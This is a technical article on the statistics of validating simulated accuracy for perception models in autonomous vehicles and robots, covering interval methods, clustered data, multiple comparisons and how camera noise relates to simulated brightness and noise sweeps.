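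Listing a probability for every combination of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable when the ODD also includes weather, roads and traffic. In Wiesbrock's method, developed for automatic trains, the modeller divides the ODD into classes of situation and specifies only how often each condition occurs on its own, with a formula for how one condition depends on another. Software then computes the probabilities of the combinations. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the failure rate is about the same for every situation within a class, though Wiesbrock accepts that this is hardly possible to do systematically. The tests must also include every class that occurs with a non-negligible probability, because weighting the results cannot make up for a condition, such as fog, that was never tested.

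Once the classes and their probabilities are set, a tester can calculate when to stop testing. If the permitted failure rate is 10% and the developer expects 5%, a test with a 5% chance of error in either direction needs 291 random cases. For a permitted rate of one in 10,000 and an expected rate of half that, it needs about 315,000.

Even when the average miss rate is correct, the rate for one group may be unacceptable. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. Its miss rate is 10⁻¹⁰ for people with light skin and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the detector passes, although it misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group. A similar rule makes sense for light levels, because accuracy at noon doesn't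 protect a pedestrian at night.

### Correcting simulated accuracy with paired photographs

Weighting doesn't help if the altered images differ from what the camera would record. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) gives an example from spaceflight, in which a model trained on synthetic images estimated a satellite's position and orientation. Dolgov used further synthetic images to set error regions that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On real photographs of a satellite mock-up, the regions contained the true rotation only 21–38% of the time under one kind of lighting and 9–15% under a harsher one. The simulator lacked the bright reflections, hard shadows and saturated pixels of real images, and the model's stated confidence did not reveal the problem.

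Prediction-powered inference is a way to measure such a gap and subtract it. The tester evaluates the model on many simulated images and on a small number of pairs, each consisting of a real image and its simulated counterpart. For a dim-light test, someone could photograph a scene in good light and again in dim light, then darken the first photograph in software. The darkened file and the dim photograph form a pair. The corrected accuracy is

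(accuracy on all N simulated images) + (average of real minus simulated over n pairs)

where each image scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(s² / N + d² / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the simulated scores and d is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs.

Suppose the model gets 93% of 20,000 simulated images right, which alone gives an interval of 93% ± 0.35 points. The tester then collects 400 pairs, each with a real image and a simulated one. The model is right on both images or wrong on both in 364 pairs, right only on the simulated image in 26, and right only on the real one in 10. The average difference is (10 − 26)/400, or −4 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The corrected accuracy is therefore 89% ± 3.0 points. The original interval was far too narrow to contain this value. Even two million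 simulated images would shrink the corrected margin only from 2.96 to 2.94 points.

However, the correction barely reduces the number of real photographs needed. If the model got 89% of the 400 real photographs right, those photographs alone would give a margin of ±3.1 points. The simulated images help only when the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores, and here the standard deviations are 0.30 for the differences and 0.31 for the real scores. The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which individual images the model fails on. Even if the 4-point gap came from 16 pairs in which the model failed only on the real photograph, with no disagreements the other way, the margin would still be about ±2.0 points.

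Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, get more out of the same data by multiplying every simulated score by a factor chosen to suit the correlation ρ between real and simulated scores. With the best factor, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the real scores / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

In the example ρ is about 0.46 and the factor about 0.55, which reduces the margin to ±2.7 points.

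| Data used | Accuracy and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated images | 93% ± 0.35 |
| 400 real photographs | 89% ± 3.1 |
| Both, with the plain correction | 89% ± 3.0 |
| Both, with the best factor | 89% ± 2.7 |

By the formula in *Sim2Val*, about 320 pairs would match the precision of 400 real photographs, a saving of a fifth.

Experiments on robots show savings of a similar size. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested control policies that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulated ones for the first policy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. The method shrank the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 and saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When Badithela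 and colleagues limited that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. A tester should therefore estimate the correlation on a few dozen pairs before running a large simulation.

Badithela and colleagues also criticise the intervals in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimated from the sample. With few pairs, that estimate can be too low. Badithela and colleagues found in their checks that the *Sim2Val* intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated trials. Their own intervals are valid at any sample size, but only if the real and simulated cases come from the same population. Their robot experiments met this condition only approximately, because the real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen goods, and the extra simulated ones came from a separate online collection.

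Some pairs of real and rendered frames already exist for driving. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates real driving videos frame by frame from the same camera positions. Such pairs are suitable for testing the renderer, but they cover only the lighting in the original videos.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains why a tester should not use the same pairs to adjust the simulator and to correct its results. The correction is valid even when the predictions are poor, as long as they are independent of the data used for the correction. If a tester picks σ and b so that the altered files match the 400 dim photographs, the differences within those pairs will be smaller than in new pairs, and the interval will be too narrow. Vassilev and colleagues, who ran more than 10,000 simulated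 scenarios, used a limited set of drives in a physical car to calibrate their synthetic scenes. That was a sensible use of the drives, but an unbiased correction would need new ones.

The 400 pairs can come from different settings. If the tester draws conditions at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the ODD, the pairs correct the accuracy over the whole ODD. This takes far fewer photographs than collecting 400 for each of 35 settings, but less common conditions get few pairs. If a tenth of the pairs are from night driving, the margin for night driving alone is about ±9 points.

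### From an error rate to a collision

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the van can still stop if it detects her in any of the next ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses happen because her dark coat is against a dark wall, the detector may miss her in all ten images whenever it misses her in one, which would make the chance one in ten. The detector would have the same accuracy in a sweep in both cases.

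Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, derive a bound on the probability of a collision from measured detection rates. They apply it to a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when its detector reports one. The method runs as follows:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example of five metres each.
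2. In each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. To have 95% confidence in 20 bins together, each interval needs 99.75%.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate changes with distance even inside a bin. The amount comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the data.
4. Combine the intervals with a model of the car's motion and brakes. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop that the intervals allow.

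Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images to measure the detection rates, then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car crashed in 330 runs, so the true collision probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Their bounds contained this range at every bin width they tried. An earlier method, which treated the observed detection rates as exact, gave bounds that never contained the true value. Without the widening step, their own method worked only for narrow bins.

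This is good evidence that a point estimate of accuracy is not a safe input to a system analysis. However, the bounds become quite loose when the bins are wide, and the guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within each bin. The detection rates also depend on distance alone, so in the dark coat example, a single interval for each distance would mix pedestrians the detector nearly always finds with those it nearly always misses. The tester would need separate intervals for the two groups. Both the training runs and the crashes in this study took place in simulation, with one red car as the obstacle.

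A sweep could supply the detection rates if the tester recorded the distance to each object and kept the results for each setting separate. The model checker would then return a collision probability for each combination of noise and brightness, and the ODD weights would apply to those probabilities instead of to accuracy.

### Confidence before and after a failure

A safety argument also has to combine tests from before deployment with experience afterwards. Salako and Muhammad do this with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which few people can justify, and updates it as results come in. The conservative version requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand", and gives the lowest confidence that would result from any distribution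 consistent with that belief.

Let a be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate meets a target t, and let b be the higher rate that the argument has to rule out. After n independent trials without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is at most b is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula is for an assessor who assumes that a good model only just meets the target and a bad one is only just worse than b, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. With t = 0.001 and b = 0.01, reaching 95% confidence takes 83 trials without a failure if a = 0.9 and 326 if a = 0.5.

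A sweep can contribute to the argument by informing the value of a. Salako and Muhammad list robustness analyses among the evidence that can inform it, along with independent tests and experience with similar systems. If a good sweep justified raising a from 0.5 to 0.9, it would replace 243 trials. But nobody has a formula for how far a given table of accuracies should raise a, so this step depends on expert judgement.

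The paper's main result is how many correct decisions it takes to restore confidence after a failure. A monitor that decides whether a car should brake can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a hazard, and many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who is initially 90% sure that the failure rate is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, which raises confidence to 95%, and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to return to 95%, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10¹³. Under a weaker starting belief, which allows that a good monitor might almost never make one type of error, no finite number of correct decisions is enough.

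Recording only that the monitor failed, and not how, makes the conclusion too optimistic, even though the method is meant to be cautious. A sceptic who knows that the monitor missed a hazard can suppose that good monitors hardly ever do that, even if they sometimes brake for nothing, and so treat the miss as strong evidence of a bad monitor. Without that detail, the analysis can't account for this possibility. The missing detail makes no difference while there are no failures.

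Salako and Muhammad chose the numbers for illustration and did not link them to accident rates. The finding still applies to sweep reports, where a detector's table should separate missed pedestrians from false alarms, because a single accuracy figure discards information that may matter elsewhere in the safety argument.

The calculation also treats successive decisions as independent. In a variant that allows some doubt about this, confidence first rises with failure-free operation and eventually falls, since a long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The results hold only until the software or the surroundings change significantly, so the argument includes monitoring. For example, the van's operator could log the share of time the camera spends in the dark. If that share rises above the 20% calculated earlier, the claim of 90% accuracy no longer holds, even if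 nobody has changed the model.

### Whether such arguments can pass weak evidence

Critics can object that an argument with this many parts gives a determined team many ways to reach the answer it wants. If the van fails at w = 20%, the team can estimate that the van will spend only 10% of its time in the dark, which raises its accuracy to 91.1%. If the assessor needs 95% confidence, an expert can declare an initial confidence of a = 0.95, and the formula then requires no trials. A long document that explains why each gap doesn't matter can make a weak sweep look respectable. A public failure limit of the kind Levy and Perl propose is harder to explain away.

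Supporters reply that a single number depends on similar choices without showing them. Whoever runs a sweep picks the stated range, the noise formula and the distribution of settings, and a generous choice of any of them can turn a failure into a pass. A safety argument at least records these choices so that a reviewer can challenge them. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every reasonably defensible value of *a*. They also point to Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety arguments that requires the team to state and answer the reasons each claim might be false. Wiesbrock suggests that the customer and developer agree on the model of the ODD as part of the requirements, so that testers can work from it independently of the developer.

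The reply is more convincing about openness than about rigour, because a documented assumption can still be false, and the safeguards work only if the reviewer is competent and free to reject the argument. Some parts of the argument leave much less room for negotiation than others. For example, if an independent tester draws 400 pairs at random from the agreed ODD and measures 89% ± 3.0 points, the lower limit is 86%, so the model misses a 90% threshold however confident its developers were.

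## What the reported confidence interval covers

In the 35-setting example, the classifier gets 93.0% of the photographs right at σ = 0.04 and b = −0.2, with a 95% margin of about 1.1 points. The usual interval covers only how much the accuracy would vary if the tester repeated the test with 2,000 new photographs. It doesn't cover the variation from retraining the classifier, driving through another city or using a different camera.

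### What the tester draws at random

A confidence interval depends on the sampling unit, which is what the tester draws independently from a larger population. For one cell of the table, the unit is a photograph together with its noise pattern.

| Source of variation | Does the usual interval for one cell include it? |
|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes |
| Noise patterns | Yes, if each photograph gets its own random pattern |
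| Scenes | Only if each scene supplies one photograph |
| Training runs | No |
| Cameras | No |

If one camera took all the photographs, no formula can estimate from them how much results vary between cameras.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, distinguish uncertainty about a finished model from variation in the whole learning procedure, which includes the training data and the random seed. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) makes the same distinction when it notes that the shaded bands in its plots reflect only the choice of test images. Leaving out training variation is fine for a buyer who installs the exact weights that were tested, but it matters to a developer who retrains the model every month and wants to keep the certificate.

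In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured how much retraining can matter. Their software restores blurred, noisy microscope images before a detector looks for defects, and either returns each image automatically or sends it to a person. To pass, it had to meet two limits of 15%, one on returned images of defects in which the detector found less than a quarter of the defect's pixels, and the other on returned images with too many false detections. Yang and Wang trained the system five times with different random seeds and certified each version on the same set of images. One version passed, two found no usable rule for returning images, one missed both limits, and one missed the limit on false detections. Nobody could have predicted the other four failures from the passing version's bounds, which were 13.5% and 11.3%.

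### Four interval methods near 100%

The textbook shortcut from the first section, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is called the Wald interval. It computes the standard error from the observed accuracy p̂. The Wilson interval instead contains every accuracy p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

so the standard error comes from the candidate value p. With z = 1.96, the solution is

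[k + z²/2 ± z · √(n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The centre of this interval is almost the accuracy the tester would get after adding two right and two wrong answers to the sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. The percentile bootstrap draws n results from the sample with replacement, computes their accuracy, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the accuracies.

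With 1,860 correct out of 2,000, all four methods give nearly the same interval. The table compares them for 50 photographs. For a true accuracy of 98%, the last column gives each method's coverage, the share of samples whose interval contains the true accuracy.

| Method | 49 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 94.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
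| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% | 92.9% to 100% | 98% |

A model with 98% accuracy gets every answer right in 36% of samples of 50. The Wald interval then has zero width, as in the first section, and so does the bootstrap interval, because resampling 50 correct answers never produces a wrong one. Both intervals miss the true value. The Wilson interval misses it when the sample contains three or more failures, which puts the upper limit below 98%. This error understates the model's accuracy, so it does little harm to a certificate based on the lower limit.

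*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared methods for computing confidence intervals in simulations with 10 to 250 cases and true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95. The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding an equal number of artificial right and wrong answers before resampling. With 50 of 50 right, adding one of each gives an interval from 94.2% to 100%, while adding two of each reduces the lower limit to 90.7%, so the tester should decide in advance how many to add.

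*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using normal approximations, such as the Wald interval, with fewer than a few hundred data points. The number of failures also matters. With 2 failures in 2,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.24% using the Wald interval and 0.36% using Clopper–Pearson. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) stresses judging the margin of error relative to the proportion itself. The Clopper–Pearson interval here is narrow when expressed as accuracy, from 99.64% to 99.99%, but the failure rate at one end is 30 times the rate at the other.

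Statisticians disagree about whether Wilson or Clopper–Pearson is the better default. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Wilson for most practical work, because its coverage is close to the stated level on average and Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that Clopper–Pearson gives the shortest equal-tailed intervals, on average, among methods that guarantee their level. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the natural choice for a certificate, which is meant to guarantee its confidence level. In practice, the choice of interval rarely changes the decision. In the first section's example with a 90% threshold, both methods require 1,827 correct answers. When Yang and Wang recomputed their bounds with Wilson's formula, the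 largest fell from 16.8% to 16.6%, and every version that had failed still failed.

### Detection scores

Testers usually score object detectors by mean average precision, which is not a proportion of correct answers. For each class, they rank all the detections in the test set by the model's confidence. Going down the list, they record the precision at each correct detection, which is the share of detections so far that are correct. In its simplest form, average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects of that class, and mean average precision is the average over classes.

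Suppose the test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes, three of them correct. If the false box ranks third by confidence, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0)/4, or 0.69. If it ranks first, the average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 0)/4, or 0.48, even though the detector found the same pedestrians. Binomial formulas don't apply to average precision because a false box in one image can lower the credit for correct detections in other images.

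The usual solution is to bootstrap over whole images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports 99.9% intervals for the leading results, which the organisers computed by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement and rescoring each entry each time, as an earlier contest had done.

This bootstrap works poorly for rare classes. If cyclists appear in 3 of 2,000 images, about 5% of resamples contain no cyclists, and the tester needs a rule for scoring those resamples. If the detector found every cyclist perfectly and raised no false alarms, the class scores 1 in all the other resamples, which don't reflect how uncertain a score based on three images is. Mean average precision gives cyclists the same weight as cars, so the problem also affects the overall score. André and colleagues found a similar effect in 24 medical imaging tasks, using 19 models for each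 type of task. Scores that weight classes equally needed more cases for a reliable interval than scores that weight cases equally. The number of cases needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the score and the task.

### 70,000 results from 2,000 photographs

Across all 35 settings, the tester has 70,000 results. If 93% are right, the Wald formula gives a margin of error of ±0.19 percentage points. The formula assumes that the results are independent, but results for the same photograph tend to agree, because some photographs are hard at almost every setting and others are easy at all of them.

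Let n be the number of photographs, m the number of settings, and ρ the correlation between two results for the same photograph. The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is 70,000 / 21.4, or about 3,300. The margin is then ±0.87 points, more than four times the first figure. Adding settings hardly narrows it, because the effective sample size can never exceed 2,000/0.6, or 3,333. The same limit applies to adding thousands of new noise patterns to the same photographs, if the results are equally correlated.

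The tester can avoid estimating ρ by computing, for each photograph, the share of the 35 settings at which the model is right, and treating the 2,000 shares as the data. In this example their standard deviation is 0.20, and 1.96 × 0.20/√2,000 gives 0.87 points again. If some settings are more common than others in the ODD, the tester weights them accordingly when computing each share.

A tester who needs only the average can also draw one random setting for each photograph from the stated distribution. This yields 2,000 independent results, so the exact binomial interval applies, with a margin of about ±1.1 points. This method takes 2,000 runs of the model instead of 70,000, and the draws can include values between the grid points.

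### Resampling photographs and scenes

For more complicated statistics, such as the largest drop between neighbouring settings, a cluster bootstrap keeps related results together:

1. Draw 2,000 photographs from the original 2,000 with replacement. Some come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. For every photograph drawn, take all 35 of its results.
3. Recompute the whole statistic from these results.
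4. Repeat 5,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

*SPARC* (2026), a study of models that match images with captions, uses this procedure with 5,000 resamples and keeps every corrupted view of an image with the original. It warns that SciPy's standard bootstrap function can't determine from a flat list which results share an image, so the user has to supply the grouping.

Photographs may also come in groups. Suppose the 2,000 photographs come from 100 drives, with 20 from each, and the shares for two photographs from the same drive have a correlation of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, and the margin becomes ±2.3 points. The 70,000 results then give about as much precision as 490 independent ones. In the bootstrap, the tester would draw 100 drives with replacement and keep all the photographs from each.

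With only a few drives, even this interval is too narrow. Anglin, who studied data with several texts per person, found that accurate formula-based intervals need both the effective sample size and the right number of degrees of freedom. With ten drives, the t distribution has nine degrees of freedom, so the factor 1.96 rises to 2.26. Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people first and then texts within each person. It was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

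A robotics study, *HOG-WAM* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the effect can be. Dong and colleagues tested FastWAM, an earlier model that controls a robot from camera images, on a simulated benchmark with added noise. FastWAM attempted each of 50 tasks 100 times and succeeded in 78.9% of the 5,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of ±1.1 points. Dong and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead and got an interval of 72.1% to 85.0%, about as wide as for 150 independent attempts.

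Yang and Wang treat each microscope image as independent, but the public data don't record which images came from the same wafer or production lot. They warn that their bounds may therefore be too optimistic. For clustered production data, they recommend sampling whole clusters or using an analysis that accounts for the dependence.

Dependence can also help the tester. Suppose two models get 93% and 92% of the same 2,000 photographs right. If only the better model is right on 40 photographs and only the worse one on 20, the difference is 1 percentage point with a margin of ±0.76, so it is distinguishable from zero even though the models' separate intervals overlap. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* warns readers about its overlapping bands for the same reason. The tester should therefore compute the difference for each photograph, or within each bootstrap resample,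 instead of comparing the separate intervals.

### Thirty-five intervals at once

If the 35 intervals were independent, the chance that at least one misses the true accuracy would be

1 − 0.95³⁵ = 83%

However, the cells share photographs, so their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 45%, still far above the 5% for a single interval.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals. For 95% confidence in all 35 intervals together, each needs a level of 1 − 0.05/35, or 99.86%. The factor 1.96 rises to 3.19, and the margin at σ = 0.04 and b = −0.2 grows from 1.1 to 1.8 points. The correction is valid under any dependence between cells, provided each interval is valid on its own.

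A simultaneous band can be slightly narrower than Bonferroni intervals because it accounts for the correlation between cells. In every bootstrap resample of photographs, the tester finds the cell whose accuracy has moved furthest from its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest movements, c, replaces the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.19 in every cell's interval. With a correlation of 0.6, c would be about 3.0. The bootstrap fails when accuracy is near 100%, so Bonferroni with Clopper–Pearson intervals is safer there.

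A claim about the worst setting needs no correction for the number of settings tested. Suppose the tester certifies the model only if all 35 lower limits are above 90%. If the true accuracy at some setting is below 90%, the tester can certify the model only if that setting's lower limit is above its true accuracy, which happens in at most 2.5% of samples. By the same reasoning, the lowest of the 35 limits is a 97.5% lower bound on accuracy at the worst tested setting.

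The correction is necessary when the tester drops the settings that failed and certifies the rest, because each setting then has its own chance to pass by luck. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) certify regions of settings in this way for models that control simulated robots. They add noise to the robot's sensor readings and actions at nine combinations of strength, with 10,000 trials at each. A setting passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, at 90% confidence for all nine together. They start every trial from a fresh random state with fresh noise because the exact interval requires independent trials. One model passed at seven settings. At an eighth it failed 464 times (4.64%), but the corrected bound was 5.14%, so that setting was excluded from the region. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.92% and the setting would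 have passed.

Dong and colleagues state that they did not correct their intervals for multiple comparisons. Their second benchmark has 10,030 variants of 40 tasks, in seven categories of change. To compute the intervals, they resampled whole tasks 20,000 times, keeping both models' results on each variant together. Under sensor noise, their model's success rate was 4.75 percentage points higher than FastWAM's, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 8.74. Under changed lighting, it was 2.54 points lower, with an interval from −7.65 to 1.30. Sensor noise was the only category whose interval excluded zero. If the bootstrap results are roughly normal, a Bonferroni correction for seven categories widens that interval to about −0.6 to 10.1, which includes zero.

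If noise and lighting had been the only two planned comparisons, the corrected interval for noise would run from about 0.3 to 9.2 and still exclude zero. A 4-point gain under noise on the other benchmark also makes chance alone a less likely explanation. But both benchmarks used only one trained version of each model, so neither interval includes variation between training runs, which Dong and colleagues identify as a separate source of variation.

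### Choices made after seeing the results

All of these confidence levels assume that the tester fixed the model, the stated range and the scoring rule before looking at the test results. Each of Yang and Wang's certificates has at most a 10% chance of passing a system that should fail. They calculate that if a developer could install whichever of the five trained versions passed, the guaranteed limit on that chance would rise to 5 × 10%, or 50%, so they don't recommend the one version that passed. A buyer choosing among the four robot models tested in *CORE-RL* faces the same problem, because the correction covers nine settings for one model but not the choice of model.

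Reporting only the best result also inflates the accuracy. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 93% and each is tested on its own 2,000 photographs, the best of the ten will score about 93.9% on average. An ordinary confidence interval around 93.9% doesn't account for this selection. The same is true if the ten candidates are score thresholds for one detector, although the inflation is smaller when results vary together, as they usually do on shared photographs.

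A tester can just as easily choose the range after the test. In the earlier example with 70% accuracy at the five darkest settings, leaving those settings out raises the plain average from 91.4% to 95%. The new average may accurately describe the other 30 settings, but a reader who sees only the narrower range will think the tester had planned to stop there.

The pass mark is a partial exception. If the lower limit is 91.8%, the claim that accuracy is at least 91.8% keeps its confidence level whatever pass mark the tester later adopts. But if the tester sets the mark at 91% after seeing that limit, the model had no chance of failing.

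Stopping a test early can make the reported confidence too high. GS and colleagues ran a fixed 10,000 trials per setting, but suggest that testers could save effort by adding trials only while a pass still looks possible. By their calculations, a model meets a 5% limit at 90% confidence after 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. A model with a failure rate just above 5% has about a 10% chance of passing a single test of 45 trials. If the tester checks at all four points and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 20%. A tester who wants to stop early must either use a bound designed for early stopping, such as the adaptive inequality in *PRoA*, or divide the permitted error among the planned checks.

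Exploring the data doesn't undermine the certificate if the certificate is then computed from new data. Yang and Wang used about 30% of their calibration images to choose a threshold for returning images and kept the other 70% to compute the exact bounds. A developer who fails, adjusts the model and tests again on the same 70% loses that protection, because those images are no longer new.

### What to report

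An interval can support claim 1, on accuracy at each tested setting, or claim 2, on the average over a stated distribution, if the report includes:

- the population of images, how the tester drew from it, and the numbers of photographs, scenes and cameras
- the noise and brightness formula, every value of σ and b, and whether each photograph got its own noise pattern
- the sampling unit and the interval method, with the number of failures in each cell or of objects in each class
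- whether the confidence level applies to each setting separately or to all of them together
- for claim 2, the distribution of settings, and an interval computed from whole photographs or scenes
- the exact version of the model, and how many times the developer trained it
- the models, ranges and score thresholds that the tester tried, and which of them the tester fixed before seeing any results
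- the rule for ending the test

Few of these items require extra experiments. A tester who has kept the result for every photograph can recompute the intervals in minutes. Increasing the number of scenes takes more work, because the tester has to collect new ones.

### Sampling error and simulation error

A report can include everything on this list and still be wrong about real dim light, because the error of a simulated result has two parts:

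observed simulated accuracy − real accuracy = (observed simulated accuracy − true simulated accuracy) + (true simulated accuracy − real accuracy)

The interval covers only the first bracket, sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second bracket is simulation error, which depends on how well the formula imitates the camera and does not change with the number of images the tester alters.

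Suppose again that the true simulated accuracy is 93% and the real accuracy is 89%. With 100 simulated images, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains 89% in about 84% of samples. With 2,000 images, it practically never does, because the larger test estimates the simulated accuracy more precisely and the interval narrows around 93%.

A change in what the images show can cause the same kind of error. In Yang and Wang's study, the one version that passed had an upper bound of 13.5% on how often the detector missed most of a defect in a returned image. The rate was 90.3% on defect types they had kept out of training and certification. They caution that their blur and noise don't represent any specific microscope's imaging process.

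Extra noise patterns, settings and renderings come from the same formula, so they repeat its error. Estimating that error requires camera images, such as the 400 pairs in the previous section.

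## How simulated noise and brightness compare with what a camera records

In dimmer light, a camera's pictures become both darker and grainier because fewer photons reach the sensor. A sweep varies brightness and noise separately, so its grid includes a picture darkened by 0.3 with no added noise and one brightened by 0.3 with noise of σ = 0.08. Whether a camera would record either picture depends on how it converts light into pixel values.

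### From photons to a finished image

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, describes the first part of this process in its standard 1288, a common method for measuring cameras:

1. Photons strike a pixel during the exposure time.
2. The sensor absorbs some of them, and each absorbed photon releases an electron. The share it absorbs is the quantum efficiency.
3. The electronics convert the pixel's charge to a voltage and amplify it.
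4. A converter rounds the result to a whole number, the raw value. The gain, K, is the number of grey levels per electron, and a higher ISO setting means a higher gain.

The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw values into a finished image. On most colour sensors each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the ISP estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). It also reduces noise, applies a tone curve that lightens the darker areas, and usually compresses the file. Sensor noise enters before all of these steps, but the sweep adds its noise after them.

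### The signal-to-noise ratio

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects μ electrons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution with variance μ. This is shot noise, and no camera can avoid it. The electronics add read noise, which is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of r electrons whatever the light. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

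SNR = μ / √(μ + r²)

This is the Poisson–Gaussian model, to which EMVA adds a small term for rounding. If r = 3, a bright pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100. With one hundredth of the light, it collects 100 electrons and the ratio falls to 100/√109, or about 9.6.

Software can make the bright picture equally dark by dividing every value by 100. This also divides the noise by 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays near 100 until the software rounds the values.

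Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% less light than the wall behind her. In good light, a coat pixel collects 9,000 electrons and a wall pixel 10,000. The difference is 1,000 electrons and its noise is √(9,009 + 10,009) = 138, so the ratio of difference to noise is 7.3. At one hundredth of the light, the difference is 10 electrons and its noise is 14.4, so the ratio is 0.7. A detector can still find the coat by averaging over many pixels, but doing so is much harder. Dividing the bright picture by 100 instead leaves the ratio at 7.3. The sweep's shift b also leaves it at 7.3, because it moves both pixels by the same amount and doesn't change the noise.

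Rounding the pixel values of a darkened image doesn't add the noise found in a real dark photograph. If the wall and coat have values of 200 and 180 in an 8-bit file, dividing by 100 and rounding gives 2 for both, so they merge into a uniform patch.

### Which settings a camera can produce

The table shows one mid-grey pixel from a hypothetical camera as the light falls. The camera reaches white at 10,000 electrons on its lowest gain, has r = 3 at every gain, and keeps its exposure time fixed. Its auto exposure raises the gain to hold the picture's brightness steady, up to 64 times the lowest gain. Values are on a scale from 0 to 1, before the tone curve.

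| Light | Gain | Electrons | Pixel value | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 313 | 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 1/64 | 64 | 78 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| 1/128 | 64 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 1/256 | 64 | 20 | 0.125 | 0.034 |

As a scene gets darker, the camera raises its gain, so noise increases while brightness stays the same. Once the gain reaches its limit, the picture darkens and σ falls, although the noise keeps growing relative to the signal. The camera therefore follows a single path through the grid of noise and brightness values. If its auto exposure works as intended, it never comes near σ = 0.08 with b = +0.3, because it would lower the gain first. A tester who rejects a model for failing at that point is relying on an image the camera wouldn't produce.

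The grid can also leave out pictures that the camera takes. If the maker raises the gain limit to 256, the pixel in the last row stays at 0.5 but its noise rises to 0.137, above the sweep's maximum of 0.08.

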